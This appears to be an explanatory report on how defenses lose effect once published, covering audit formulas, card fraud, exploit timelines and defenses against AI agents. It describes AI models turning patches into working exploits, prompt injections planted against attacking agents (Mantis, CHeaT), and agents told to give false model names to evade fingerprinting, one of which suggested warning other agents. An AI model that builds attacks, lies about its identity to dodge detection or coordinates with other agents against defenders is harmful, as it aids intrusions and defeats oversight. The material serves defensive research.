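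In *Wilder v. Commissioner* (1985), a taxpayer asked for the score the IRS had given his tax return. The IRS argued that releasing such scores might let taxpayers work out the scoring system and get around it. The argument makes sense, because a score reveals more than a yes-or-no answer. Someone with several returns and their scores could see how much each entry had raised or lowered the total.

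Without scores, a taxpayer gets very little information about what triggers an audit. He files once a year, so a search that needs ten tries would take ten years. If he isn't audited, his score may have been low, but an examiner may also have set his return aside, or the office may have been short of staff. Someone who prepares returns for thousands of clients could learn faster by comparing the clients the IRS audits with those it doesn't.

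The IRS also audits a random sample of returns for research, and uses the results to update its formulas. A taxpayer can't avoid these random audits by studying the formulas, and the audits can turn up kinds of cheating that the formulas miss. But they are expensive. In fiscal year 2016, revenue agents closed about 17,000 audits from the random sample and about 26,000 that the formulas had selected, according to *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS.

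Secrecy doesn't guarantee that the DIF formula is good. TIGTA sorted audited returns from 2015 into four bands by DIF score. In seven of eleven classes of taxpayer, the highest band did not bring in the most additional tax per return. Some classes were tiny, though, including one with only 25 returns, and the score predicts how likely a significant change is, not how large it will be. The IRS disputed the method and said that its research audits supported the formula. In response, TIGTA widened its analysis and again found that, in most classes, the returns with the highest scores did not bring in the most tax.

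The IRS went years between updates to the secret formulas for a related score, which is meant to find unreported income. According to an IRS paper, the agency first built the formulas on tax returns for 1974 and later updated them with returns for 1985. In 1998, staff asked for another update, using returns for 1988. Secrecy may have kept the formulas useful for that long by preventing taxpayers from learning to avoid them. The formulas may also have become much less useful without anyone outside the agency being able to tell.

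### Where the fraud went after chip cards

Fraudsters who can't beat a defense may go around it. Criminals used to copy the data from a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card. A chip is much harder to copy, even for a criminal who knows how chips work. But the chip doesn't protect a purchase on a website, where the buyer only types in the card's details.

While the United States was switching to chip cards, the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2 percent in 2015 to 26.4 percent in 2016 (Federal Reserve, 2018). Over the same period, counterfeit card fraud fell from $3.0 billion to $2.6 billion, and total in-person fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion. Remote fraud, in which the card is not present, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

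The growth of online shopping can't explain all of that rise. In slides on the same survey, the Federal Reserve (2018) reported that remote fraud increased from $15.45 to $18.71 for every $10,000 spent remotely. Some criminals probably moved from shops to the internet, though the figures don't track individual criminals and cover only one year of change.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows what happened in Britain over the longer term. UK Finance is the banking industry's trade association, and its report counts the cases that its members confirmed.

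| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards: losses | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Counterfeit cards: cases | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Remote purchases: losses | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Remote purchases: cases | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
| Remote purchases: average loss per case | £300 | £132 |

British cards already had chips by 2016. UK Finance attributes the continuing fall in counterfeit fraud partly to the spread of chips abroad, since criminals had been using copies of British cards in countries that still relied on magnetic stripes.

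Losses from remote fraud peaked at £506.4 million in 2018, fell to £360.5 million in 2023 and then rose again. Banks had begun to ask for extra proof during online purchases, such as a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone. The consumer organization Which? writes that these checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly. Criminals learned to trick customers into giving them the codes.

The average loss per case fell by more than half. UK Finance credits the extra checks, which make fraud harder even when they don't stop it. The consumer group Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller purchases to avoid setting off the banks' defenses. If so, they have learned roughly where the banks' unpublished limits are. Both explanations could be true, and we can't distinguish them using national totals.

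Criminals have also turned to persuading customers to make the payment themselves. Losses from this kind of fraud rose 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million. Banks have difficulty detecting it because the real customer is using their own account. Banks now check whether the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer typed, which helps against criminals who pose as a known company or official. Losses from those scams have fallen, while losses from fake investments, fake sales and false romances reached record highs. Part of the increase comes from scams that began earlier, since victims of investment or romance scams may take years to realize what has happened.

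The banks' defenses still prevented a good deal of fraud. UK Finance estimates that its members stopped 70 pence of every pound that criminals tried to take without the customer's authorization in 2025. Card fraud also fell from about 8.4 pence per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025. Criminals moved to other methods but did not recover everything they had lost.

### What outsiders can't check

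These cases support the view that secrecy delays fraudsters. To learn how a hidden rule works, a fraudster has to make purchases, use up cards or wait for weeks, and a defender can use that time to change the rule. None of the cases shows a hidden rule that kept working for years against people who could probe it often. The tax formula may have lasted longest, but taxpayers can hardly probe it at all. The clearest long-term success, against counterfeit cards, came from a defense that doesn't depend on hiding how it works.

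Secrecy also limits how far anyone can test this view. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could not publish any of their partner's real blocking rules, so they made up a realistic example. They did release part of their data in anonymized form, which is unusual. Dal Pozzolo writes in his thesis, *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, that confidentiality keeps most such data from the public and leaves many questions about the best strategy unanswered. Even totals can be hard to get, and detailed public figures on the types of card fraud in the United States were lacking until 2016, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For* (2016).

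Companies have reasons besides security to be secretive about fraud detection. Bolton and Hand point out that a bank may not want customers to know it is a frequent target, even if it catches most of the fraud. Secrecy makes it harder for defenders to learn from one another, and Bolton and Hand describe the exchange of ideas in their field as severely limited.

Researchers could measure how SpamAssassin's public rules became less effective over time, but nobody outside a bank can measure this for the bank's rules. A direct test of secrecy would compare two similar groups of accounts protected by the same rule, with the rule published for one group and kept secret for the other. No bank appears to have reported such a test.

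## How fast does a public defense lose its effect?

A public defense can lose most of its effect within days or keep working for years. The speed depends on how soon the first attacker adapts, how quickly others copy the adaptation, and how often defenders update. In tests that Anthropic reported in June 2026, an AI model needed less than an hour to turn a published software fix into a working attack. But of the software flaws that attackers began exploiting in the first half of 2026, about three in five had been public for more than a month before the first known attack. Nobody has measured the whole process for a defense against AI agents.

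### Three clocks

Suppose the gardening forum announces its decoy thread on the first of the month. Two days later, one operator tells her agent to avoid it. Over the next few weeks, other operators copy the instruction or install a tool that contains it. At the end of the month, the forum moves the decoy to a new thread.

This story involves three lengths of time: the adaptation lag (two days here), the time the adaptation takes to spread among attackers, and the time the defender takes to change the defense and deploy the new version.

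A simple model shows how the three combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. The defense stops every attacker until day *d*, when the first adaptation appears. After that, its effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, at a rate *λ* (lambda):

effect on day *t* = exp(−*λ*(*t* − *d*))

The quantity 1/*λ* is the average time an attacker takes to pick up the adaptation once it exists. An update every *T* days restores the full effect and starts the process again. If *T* is greater than *d*, the average effect between updates is:

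average effect = [*d* + (1 − exp(−*λ*(*T* − *d*)))/*λ*] / *T*

The first term in the brackets is the number of days at full effect, and the second is the total effect remaining over later days. With a lag of 2 days, an average spread time of 10 days and an update every 30 days, the defense averages (2 + 9.4)/30, or about 38 percent of its full effect. The table shows what happens when attackers get faster.

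| Adaptation lag (*d*) | Average spread time (1/*λ*) | Time between updates (*T*) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 10 days | 30 days | 38% |
| 0.5 days | 10 days | 30 days | 33% |
| 2 days | 1 day | 30 days | 10% |
| 0.5 days | 1 day | 30 days | 5% |
| 0.5 days | 1 day | 3.9 days | 38% |

If the first attacker adapts sooner and the adaptation also spreads faster, the defense's average effectiveness falls to 5 percent, and the defender has to update about every four days to get back to 38 percent. Most of the drop comes from the faster spread. A shorter lag alone lowers the average by only five percentage points, because the defense still works against everyone except the first attacker to adapt.

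The model assumes that all attackers adapt, but many old spam techniques persisted for years after filters could catch them. If a fifth of attackers never adapt, the average in the fast case rises from 5 percent to 24 percent. The model also counts all attackers equally, which suits a forum trying to block ads better than a bank, where one skilled intruder can do most of the harm.

Two other assumptions favor the defender. The first is that each update restores the defense's full effect. In practice, an attacker who understood the last version may quickly beat a small change to it. The second is that every site installs each update the day it comes out.

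### What happens after a software flaw becomes public

The best measurements come from software vulnerabilities, because security companies record when a flaw became public and when they first saw an attack on it. The comparison with published defenses is imperfect, because a vulnerability notice describes a weakness, and the patch keeps protecting every computer that installs it. But in both cases attackers have to turn a public text into a working attack.

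Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Their data came from 11 million computers running products from the security company Symantec. Before disclosure, the attacks lasted an average of 312 days, and attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by between 2 and 100,000 times, depending on the flaw, and the number of different malicious files exploiting a flaw grew by between 183 and 85,000 times.

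Somebody already had a working attack on each flaw, so the surge after disclosure is evidence of how attacks spread, but it doesn't measure how long attackers take to adapt. Bilge and Dumitras think much of the surge came from criminals building proven attacks into other malware. Some of it may also have come from better detection. They counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterward, and antivirus companies write new detection rules once a flaw is public.

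The same data give a rough measure of how soon attacks follow disclosure. Among flaws that had no known attacks before disclosure and that malware later exploited, 42 percent were first attacked within 30 days.

The same kind of spread has happened more recently on a smaller scale. At least two groups were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more began exploiting it afterward, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

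### Why the average time to exploit is negative

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates computer break-ins, publishes the best-known series of figures on how quickly attackers exploit software flaws. Its "time-to-exploit" is the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The early figures below come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, the 2024 figure from Help Net Security, and the 2025 estimate from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

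| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

A negative average means exploitation typically began before the patch existed. Suppose attackers first exploit four flaws 60 days before the patch, 5 days before it, 10 days after it and 27 days after it. The average is −7 days, even though attackers waited for the patch in half the cases.

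A negative time to exploit can't be an adaptation lag, because attackers can't adapt to a notice that hasn't appeared yet. The series mixes how quickly attackers use public information with how often they use flaws that are still secret, called zero-days. Information Security Buzz reports that zero-days rose from 62 percent of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's data for 2021 and 2022 to 70 percent in 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days for 2025, which is high for the past decade or so. An increase in zero-days lowers the average time to exploit even if attackers use notices no faster than before.

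The dates are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 data, notes that victims and vendors often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter.

The 41 flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch in 2023 are better evidence about adaptation. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12 percent of them within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month, and that only two took longer than six months. In earlier years, at least a quarter had taken that long. So the lag between patch and exploitation was already shrinking in 2023, before AI agents could do much of the work of exploiting flaws.

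Mandiant found no consistent relationship in the 2023 data between the date a working exploit became public and the date attackers used it, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Some flaws aren't worth attacking, and others are hard to exploit even with instructions.

### The newest figures

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, counts from the day a flaw's entry appears in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) sorts newly exploited flaws by how long attackers took:

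| Time from publication to first known exploitation | 2025 (full year) | 2026 (first half) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited by the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The top row shows no steady trend, since *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives 23.6 percent for 2024. The second row shows that attackers began to exploit almost as many flaws between one day and one month after publication in half of 2026 as in all of 2025. If attackers were getting faster at using public notices, the change should appear in this row first.

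*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. But when Garrity groups flaws by publication date, he finds that attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days, much as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws rose sharply over the same months. He also warns that evidence of attacks often surfaces late. Half a year of data is too little to tell whether attackers are exploiting flaws sooner or VulnCheck is learning of some attacks sooner.

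VulnCheck's 80-day median and Mandiant's −7-day average can both be right. VulnCheck's list includes flaws that attackers first exploited years after publication, which raise its median, while Mandiant's average depends heavily on long-running zero-day attacks. For severe flaws, the median time from publication to an entry on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026).

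None of these series shows that AI caused the change. Mandiant's investigators saw attackers using AI in 2025, but Kutscher writes that most successful break-ins still came from basic human and organizational failures.

### How quickly AI can build an attack from a public notice

Laboratory tests isolate the part of the lag that AI could shorten most. In the 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited most of the known flaws when given their descriptions. GPT-3.5, open models and vulnerability scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

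A year later, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) automated the job on a much larger scale in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. Their system starts from an entry in the public catalog and collects the notice, the patch and the source code. One group of agents rebuilds the vulnerable version of the software, another writes an exploit, and another writes a program that checks whether the exploit works. Other agents criticize the results along the way so the system can correct its mistakes.

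The system reproduced 428 of 841 flaws published in 2024 and 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws, or about ten hours per flaw. That project covered only memory errors in Linux, which may be harder to reproduce than the average flaw. The agents also had an advantage in some cases because the public notice included instructions for triggering the flaw.

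In 2026, Anthropic ran similar tests with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly. From 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working attacks on more than half, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. One attack took less than a day and cost less than $2,000, while skilled people had typically needed days to weeks for such work.

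Anthropic's researchers then timed the model on flaws in Firefox and Windows. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a patch helps attackers because it "provides a roadmap to the bug." An attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what the developers changed.

For Firefox, the model first had to produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, for instance by crashing the program. It did this for 14 flaws, the first in 12 minutes. It then wrote its first working exploit in less than an hour and had eight after about 12 hours, while the other models in the test wrote four in total, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026).

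The Windows test covered 21 flaws. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports that the model produced 18 proofs of concept within six hours, the first in 31 minutes. It also built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* adds that Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the flaws. Administrators use those ratings to decide what to patch first, so a model that can exploit "unlikely" flaws makes it riskier to patch them later.

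An exploit is only part of an attack, and Anthropic acknowledges that a real campaign takes further work. The Windows exploits, for example, are useful only to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. The tests also leave out the time an attacker needs to notice a patch and decide that it matters, because they start when a researcher gives the model its task.

Other attackers may soon have similar abilities. With their safety filters off, Claude models that were already public could also build exploits, though less successfully, and The Decoder reports that open models probably have similar abilities. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, argued that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known. Anthropic's tests support that claim as far as the best models' abilities go,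 but VulnCheck's data through June 2026 don't yet show a matching surge in attacks.

### Defenders who update late

Anthropic also compared the model's speed with the time defenders take to deliver patches. Microsoft's automatic service takes seven days to deliver a patch to 90 percent of the Windows devices enrolled in it, and it forces a restart only on day 11, according to SecurityWeek. The model would have finished all eight Windows attacks before any of those devices received the patch. Mozilla's Firefox fix was public 18 days before the release that delivered it to users, so an attacker watching for fixes could have started work well before ordinary users could install it.

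The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. Many defenders take far longer, as *Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton, 2018), a study of honeypots, shows. Vetterl and Clayton noticed that popular honeypots imitated what an intruder would see after logging in but handled the opening exchange of messages slightly differently from real servers. They tried millions of variations to find the messages whose replies best distinguished honeypots from real servers, then scanned most of the internet. They could recognize a honeypot from a single packet, and they found 7,605.

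The researchers could also tell how old the software was on the 2,779 honeypots that imitated the remote-login service SSH. Owners had not updated 27 percent of these honeypots in the previous 31 months, and only 39 percent had improvements from seven months earlier.

Essentially all of the 27 percent were running Kippo, whose developer had stopped work on it in 2015 and recommended its successor, Cowrie. Their owners had no newer version to install, so they needed to switch programs. But 546 of the 758 Kippo honeypots also lacked an older fix for a fingerprint that had been public for 44 months. Cowrie was still getting updates, but only about half of the owners running it had the improvements from seven months earlier.

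Developers could also be slow to respond. In March 2017, Vetterl and Clayton told Cowrie's developer about the weakness, but by June 2018 the project had fixed only one of the issues. The researchers could not tell whether attackers were using these fingerprints, since the probes left no meaningful trace in the honeypots' logs. The makers of one honeypot were not very worried, because they had built it to catch the Mirai malware, which never checked whether it had connected to a honeypot.

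A fix to a honeypot therefore helps only the owners who install it. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, anyone with the published technique can still detect the unfixed honeypots. In the illustrative model, installing only every fourth monthly update cuts an owner's benefit from 38 percent to 10 percent, even though the attackers are no faster.

### How shared scaffolds shorten the spread

When every operator has to read about a defense and write their own workaround, adaptation spreads only as fast as operators learn. A shared scaffold removes most of that work, because once one person proposes a workaround and the project's maintainers accept it, everyone who installs the next release has it.

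TomWikiAssist's proposed fix for its scaffold would have spread this way, and Humanizer already reaches new users of Hermes Agent by default. Attack tools can spread through the same channel. Vetterl and Clayton warned in 2018 that somebody could easily add their honeypot probes to a widely used attack toolkit. Schneier on Security describes newer tools, increasingly free to use, that let AI agents carry out whole attacks. ARTEX, the attack program that Roh and colleagues tested, is a more recent example.

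Operators can neglect updates, just as honeypot owners do. A project may accept a change within a day while many of its users keep running last year's version for months. Automatic updates would remove that delay, so how fast a change spreads depends partly on an update setting unrelated to the defense.

Shared software can also help the defender. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that conventional automated attacks follow the same steps on every machine, so one patch or detection rule can stop all of them. They expect adaptive agents to take away this advantage. Agents that each work out their own response would be harder to catch with a single rule, but if thousands of agents avoid a trap in exactly the same way, defenders may be able to detect them by that behavior. An adaptation that spreads through a shared scaffold may therefore reach agents faster but also be easier to reverse.

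### Which lags have researchers measured for AI agents?

Researchers have repeatedly measured one part of the adaptation lag for AI agents, the time a model takes to turn a public notice of a software flaw into an exploit. These experiments cover dozens or hundreds of flaws and report times or costs. However, they don't test rules for detecting agents, which may be easier or harder to beat than a software flaw is to exploit.

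Each lag for a defense aimed at agents and crawlers comes from a single anecdote. The lag was at most about three days for the Wikipedia stop string, five months for Humanizer and at most seven months for Anubis. Averaging them would be meaningless because they are measured from different events and Humanizer may not work as an evasion at all. They also cover only adaptations that somebody noticed, because an operator who adapts quietly leaves no date to record.

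Nobody has measured how fast an adaptation spreads from one agent to others. Humanizer's GitHub stars don't measure use, and even a download count would include people who never use it to evade anything. Almost as little is known about how fast defenders update their defenses. The honeypot scan is more than eight years old, and there is no comparable count of websites that run an outdated version of Anubis or an old list of known agents.

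To measure how fast one defense loses its effect, a group of websites could run the same detection rule in private for a month, publish it on a set date, and keep recording what share of agents it catches, using a second, unpublished check to identify the ones it misses. The time from publication to the first drop in that share would show how long agents take to start adapting, and the rate of decline after that would show how fast the adaptation spreads. The sites' records would show when each of them installed the next version. A few sites using a different rule that stays private would show how much of the decline would have happened without publication.

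## Which defenses still work after attackers have read about them?

A defense can survive publication if reading about it doesn't give attackers an easy way around it. Closing a security hole and checking a cryptographic signature both meet that standard. Fixed strings and instructions planted for an agent to obey don't. Traps and behavioral fingerprints fall in between, because an attacker who knows about them still has to work out which item is the bait or which habit to change. A defense that survives publication can still be weak. The puzzles that websites set for crawlers are just as hard after people read the code, but solving them never took a crawler much computation.

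### Kerckhoffs's test

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the cipher must not depend on secrecy, so that no harm follows if the enemy obtains it. The mathematician Claude Shannon put this more briefly as "The enemy knows the system" (Tel Aviv University, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*).

The cipher's users still keep a key secret. If the enemy learns the key, the users can choose another in minutes, whereas replacing the method means new equipment and training for everybody. Under the principle, designers should assume that the enemy will find out about the method, but nobody has to publish it.

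Applying the test to a defense against agents means assuming that the agent's operator has read everything about the defense, then asking what the agent still lacks. For example, a company hides one fake password among 49 real ones and announces this. An attacker who reads the announcement knows that one of the 50 is fake but not which one. If he tries ten of them, he has a 20 percent chance of setting off the alarm. The choice of which password is fake works like a key, and the company can change it whenever it likes.

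This only works if the fake password looks like the others. If all the company's decoys share a recognizable feature, anyone who publishes that feature also reveals which passwords are fake. The informed agents in the Rouxii experiment identified 97 percent of the decoys because their notes described such features.

### Text that an agent can learn to ignore

The stop string on Wikipedia had no secret key. The same characters were meant to halt every agent running on Claude, so a single change to a scaffold could defeat every future use of the string. The editors couldn't switch to a new string because only the model's developer can decide what makes the model halt.

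Published signs of AI writing have a similar weakness, because an add-on such as Humanizer can prompt a model to avoid them. However, nobody has shown that this fools Wikipedia's reviewers.

Planted instructions have a longer record. An attacking agent has to read what its target sends back, and early models often obeyed instructions they found there. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used this weakness for defense in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. Their system, Mantis, ran fake services, such as a file server that let anyone log in, beside the real ones. When an agent broke into a fake service, Mantis added instructions to the reply, hidden from any person watching the screen. Waiting for the break-in gave the defender evidence that the visitor was hostile. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.

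Some of Mantis's instructions sent the agent into an endless series of pointless steps to waste its operator's time and money. Others got the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's computer, which raises legal problems. Mantis, which is open source, worked more than 95 percent of the time against agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A year later, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presented 15 techniques, most of which don't require the agent to obey an instruction. The researchers' tool, CHeaT, plants misleading text in places such as logs and file names. A false notice might convince an agent that a valuable machine isn't worth attacking, or a string of false leads might keep it busy until it loses track of its goal. The techniques protected all 11 practice machines tested, but they relied on weaknesses of the models of the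 time, such as limited memory and a tendency to follow each lead to its end. The researchers also assumed that no person would step in when an agent got stuck.

By November 2026, planted instructions had become unreliable against stronger models. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to make attacking agents reveal which model they ran on. The lead researcher had also led the work on Mantis. The team put a standard injection from a research benchmark on a decoy server. The injection asked each agent to send its model's name to a certain address. Five models, including Claude Opus 5, attacked the server in 30 runs in total. The agents sent something 27 times, but never their own model's name. Instead, they sent blanks, placeholders or a false name that one version of the text had suggested.

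The instructions also revealed the trap. The researchers set aside nine runs in which the agent had seen a network label containing the word "trap". In the other 21 runs, every agent recognized the instructions as an injection during the attack, and 12 later called the machine a honeypot or trap. They kept attacking but told their operators, and one suggested warning other agents about the server.

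An injection written for these particular models might have worked better than a standard one. Still, this kind of defense is becoming less effective, probably more because developers train their models to resist hostile instructions than because attackers have read about Mantis. Developers do this because such instructions also threaten people who use agents for ordinary work. A defense that depends on a flaw in the attacker's model stops working once the developer fixes the flaw, even if no attacker has heard of the defense.

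### How much does a puzzle cost a crawler?

Anubis passes Kerckhoffs's test because attackers can't learn from its code which number will solve a puzzle. A computer still has to try numbers until the calculation, called a hash, gives a result that starts with enough zeros.

Anubis writes the result in hexadecimal, a number system with 16 digits, so each digit has a 1 in 16 chance of being zero. The chance that the first *d* digits are all zero is 1 in 16^*d*, so a computer needs 16^*d* tries on average. When *d* is 4, that is 65,536 tries.

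In August 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* how long this takes a crawler. The Anubis software had begun blocking him from the Linux kernel's websites because he wasn't using a desktop browser. He tested a small machine that Google's cloud service offers for free, and it computed about 2.1 million hashes a second. At that speed, a puzzle with *d* = 4, the default at the time, takes about a thirtieth of a second.

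Ormandy assumed that 11,508 sites used Anubis, one for each of the project's GitHub stars. Since each solution is good for a week, a crawler would need about six minutes of computation a week on a free machine to access all of them. The number of sites is a crude guess, but it hardly affects the conclusion, because Ormandy estimated that several million sites would have to install Anubis before the crawler's computation cost one cent a month.

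A site can demand more zeros, but each extra zero multiplies everybody's work by 16. The table extends Ormandy's figures to harder puzzles:

| Zeros required (*d*) | Average tries | Time for one puzzle | Time for 11,508 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.5 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 8 seconds | 26 hours |
| 7 | 268,435,456 | 2 minutes | 17 days |

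At *d* = 6, a visitor whose phone is a tenth as fast as the free machine would wait about 80 seconds for a page. The crawler could still get into every site on the list by using that machine for 26 hours a week. Any setting that hinders the crawler hinders some visitors more, because the crawler's operator can rent fast computers while visitors have to use their own devices. Ormandy did not time any slow devices, but he points to many complaints from people who use them.

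A crawler has more work to do if a site requires a separate solution from every internet address. The crawler that used 1.4 million addresses on the Haskell project's servers would then need about 12 hours of calculation at *d* = 4. This is far more than six minutes, but one free machine could still do it.

Anubis also stopped crawlers that couldn't run the puzzle, but this helped less once crawlers such as those on Codeberg began to solve it. Published code can also contain mistakes that weaken a sound design. Ormandy noticed that Anubis accepted the same solution twice, and the maintainer fixed this within minutes of his report.

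### Names and signatures

Many agents give a name when they request a page, and a site may let certain names in. But anyone can send the same name. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an example from Cequence, which sells protection against bots. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. The visits were credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. By Cequence's count, the impostor made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents the company saw that week across five industries.

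A site can detect an impostor immediately if the real agent signs its requests. As with signed email, the agent's operator keeps one key private and publishes a matching one, so an impostor can copy the agent's name but not its signature. The signature should also cover the site's address and an expiry time, so that nobody can record a signed request and reuse it on another site or after it expires. If the private key leaks, the operator replaces it.

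Few agents seem to use Web Bot Auth, the standard that engineers are developing for this purpose, or anything like it yet. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7 percent of the legitimate agent sessions that Arkose Labs saw between July and September included no verified identity. Arkose sells fraud protection and sees only its customers' sites. Its figure also covers verified identity in general, so it doesn't show how many agents use Web Bot Auth. The web agency StudioMeyer described Google's work on the standard as still in development.

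Agent developers have a reason not to identify their agents, because a site that can recognize an agent can also block it. Meta's personal agent, Muse, looks like an ordinary Chrome browser to websites. Arkose linked none of Muse's sessions to an attack, so Muse appears to be a harmless agent that doesn't identify itself. Developers will probably sign their agents' requests only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

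As with email, a valid signature doesn't prove good intentions, since a criminal can give a signed shopping agent somebody else's password. A bigger limit is that people don't sign their requests, so a site can't turn away every unsigned visitor. A hostile agent can drop the false name and pose as a person's browser instead. Signatures would have stopped the marketplace's attackers from using a borrowed name, but the attackers could have kept trying passwords while posing as ordinary browsers.

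### Habits that are hard to hide

An agent that poses as a person may still behave differently from one. Pogorelec describes a second case from Cequence, in which a real agent visited a phone company's website while posing as a desktop browser. When a new version of that browser came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to switch to it. The new version's share of the agent's traffic rose from almost zero to about 98 percent in 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet at once.

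Now that this clue is public, an operator could remove it by updating the fleet gradually. The marketplace's attackers were detectable because they visited only the sign-in page and failed every time. That pattern was harder to hide, because they couldn't test stolen passwords without trying to sign in. They could have visited other pages too, but that would have taken extra work for each password. At another company, according to Cequence, behavioral analysis blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days, and about 82 percent of that traffic had looked too normal to trigger conventional bot detection.

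*Say Shibboleth* tests how much an attacking agent's habits reveal about its software. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords. To get it, the agent has to complete what looks like an office procedure, which includes saying which model it runs on and writing short texts such as a log entry and a risk assessment.

Simply asking the agents to name their model worked well. They often gave the names of retired models first, but the traps rejected those, and a simple rule then identified the right model in 84 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the trap. The request looked like part of the service, and in the runs the researchers could judge, no agent treated it as hostile during the attack.

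The short texts also help identify the model. The researchers break each text into fragments of two to five characters, measure how often each fragment occurs, and compare the pattern with samples from 15 known models. In the harder tests, which used a task or scaffold missing from the samples, this identified the right model in 36 to 54 percent of runs, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. Using the stated name when it was valid and the writing style otherwise identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of runs, mostly because agents told the truth about which model they were.

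A separate trap identifies the scaffold, the software around the model. Some scaffolds hide part of any password before the model sees it, so an agent that later tries to log in with a shortened password reveals that it may be running on one of these scaffolds. The trap correctly identified which of four scaffolds the attacker was using in 92 percent of runs. The researchers had written its rules beforehand, using the public source code of about twenty scaffolds. Operators who build on open-source software therefore have the same problem as defenders who publish their code, because their opponents can study it.

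Pasquini and colleagues then told six models to hide their identity and claim to be another model:

| How the researchers identified the model | No instruction to hide | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |

One added instruction made the stated name almost useless but barely affected the writing style. The combined method also fell to 8 percent, because it trusted any valid name. The researchers got it back to 79 percent by accepting a name only if they had writing samples from that model. But all three false names in the test belonged to models they had no samples from. The name of a sampled model could still fool the improved method.

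The style result needs similar caution, because the agents had to lie about their names but were not told to write differently. An operator who had read the paper might use other software to rewrite the texts, as Humanizer does with ordinary prose, which might remove the fingerprint. Scaffold habits are easier to change in principle, since some are just settings, but the operator would have to find all the relevant ones. A partial disguise can be more conspicuous than none, as Crawl4AI's stealth mode was.

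### Closing the hole

A defender who knows about a weakness can simply remove it. Ghifiardi compared this with leaving bait in its place. A page on his test server exposed a working key to protected records, and an AI agent attacked the server in 60 sessions under three conditions:

| What the page contained | Sessions in which the agent stole records | Sessions in which the server cut the agent off |
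|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing (page removed) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
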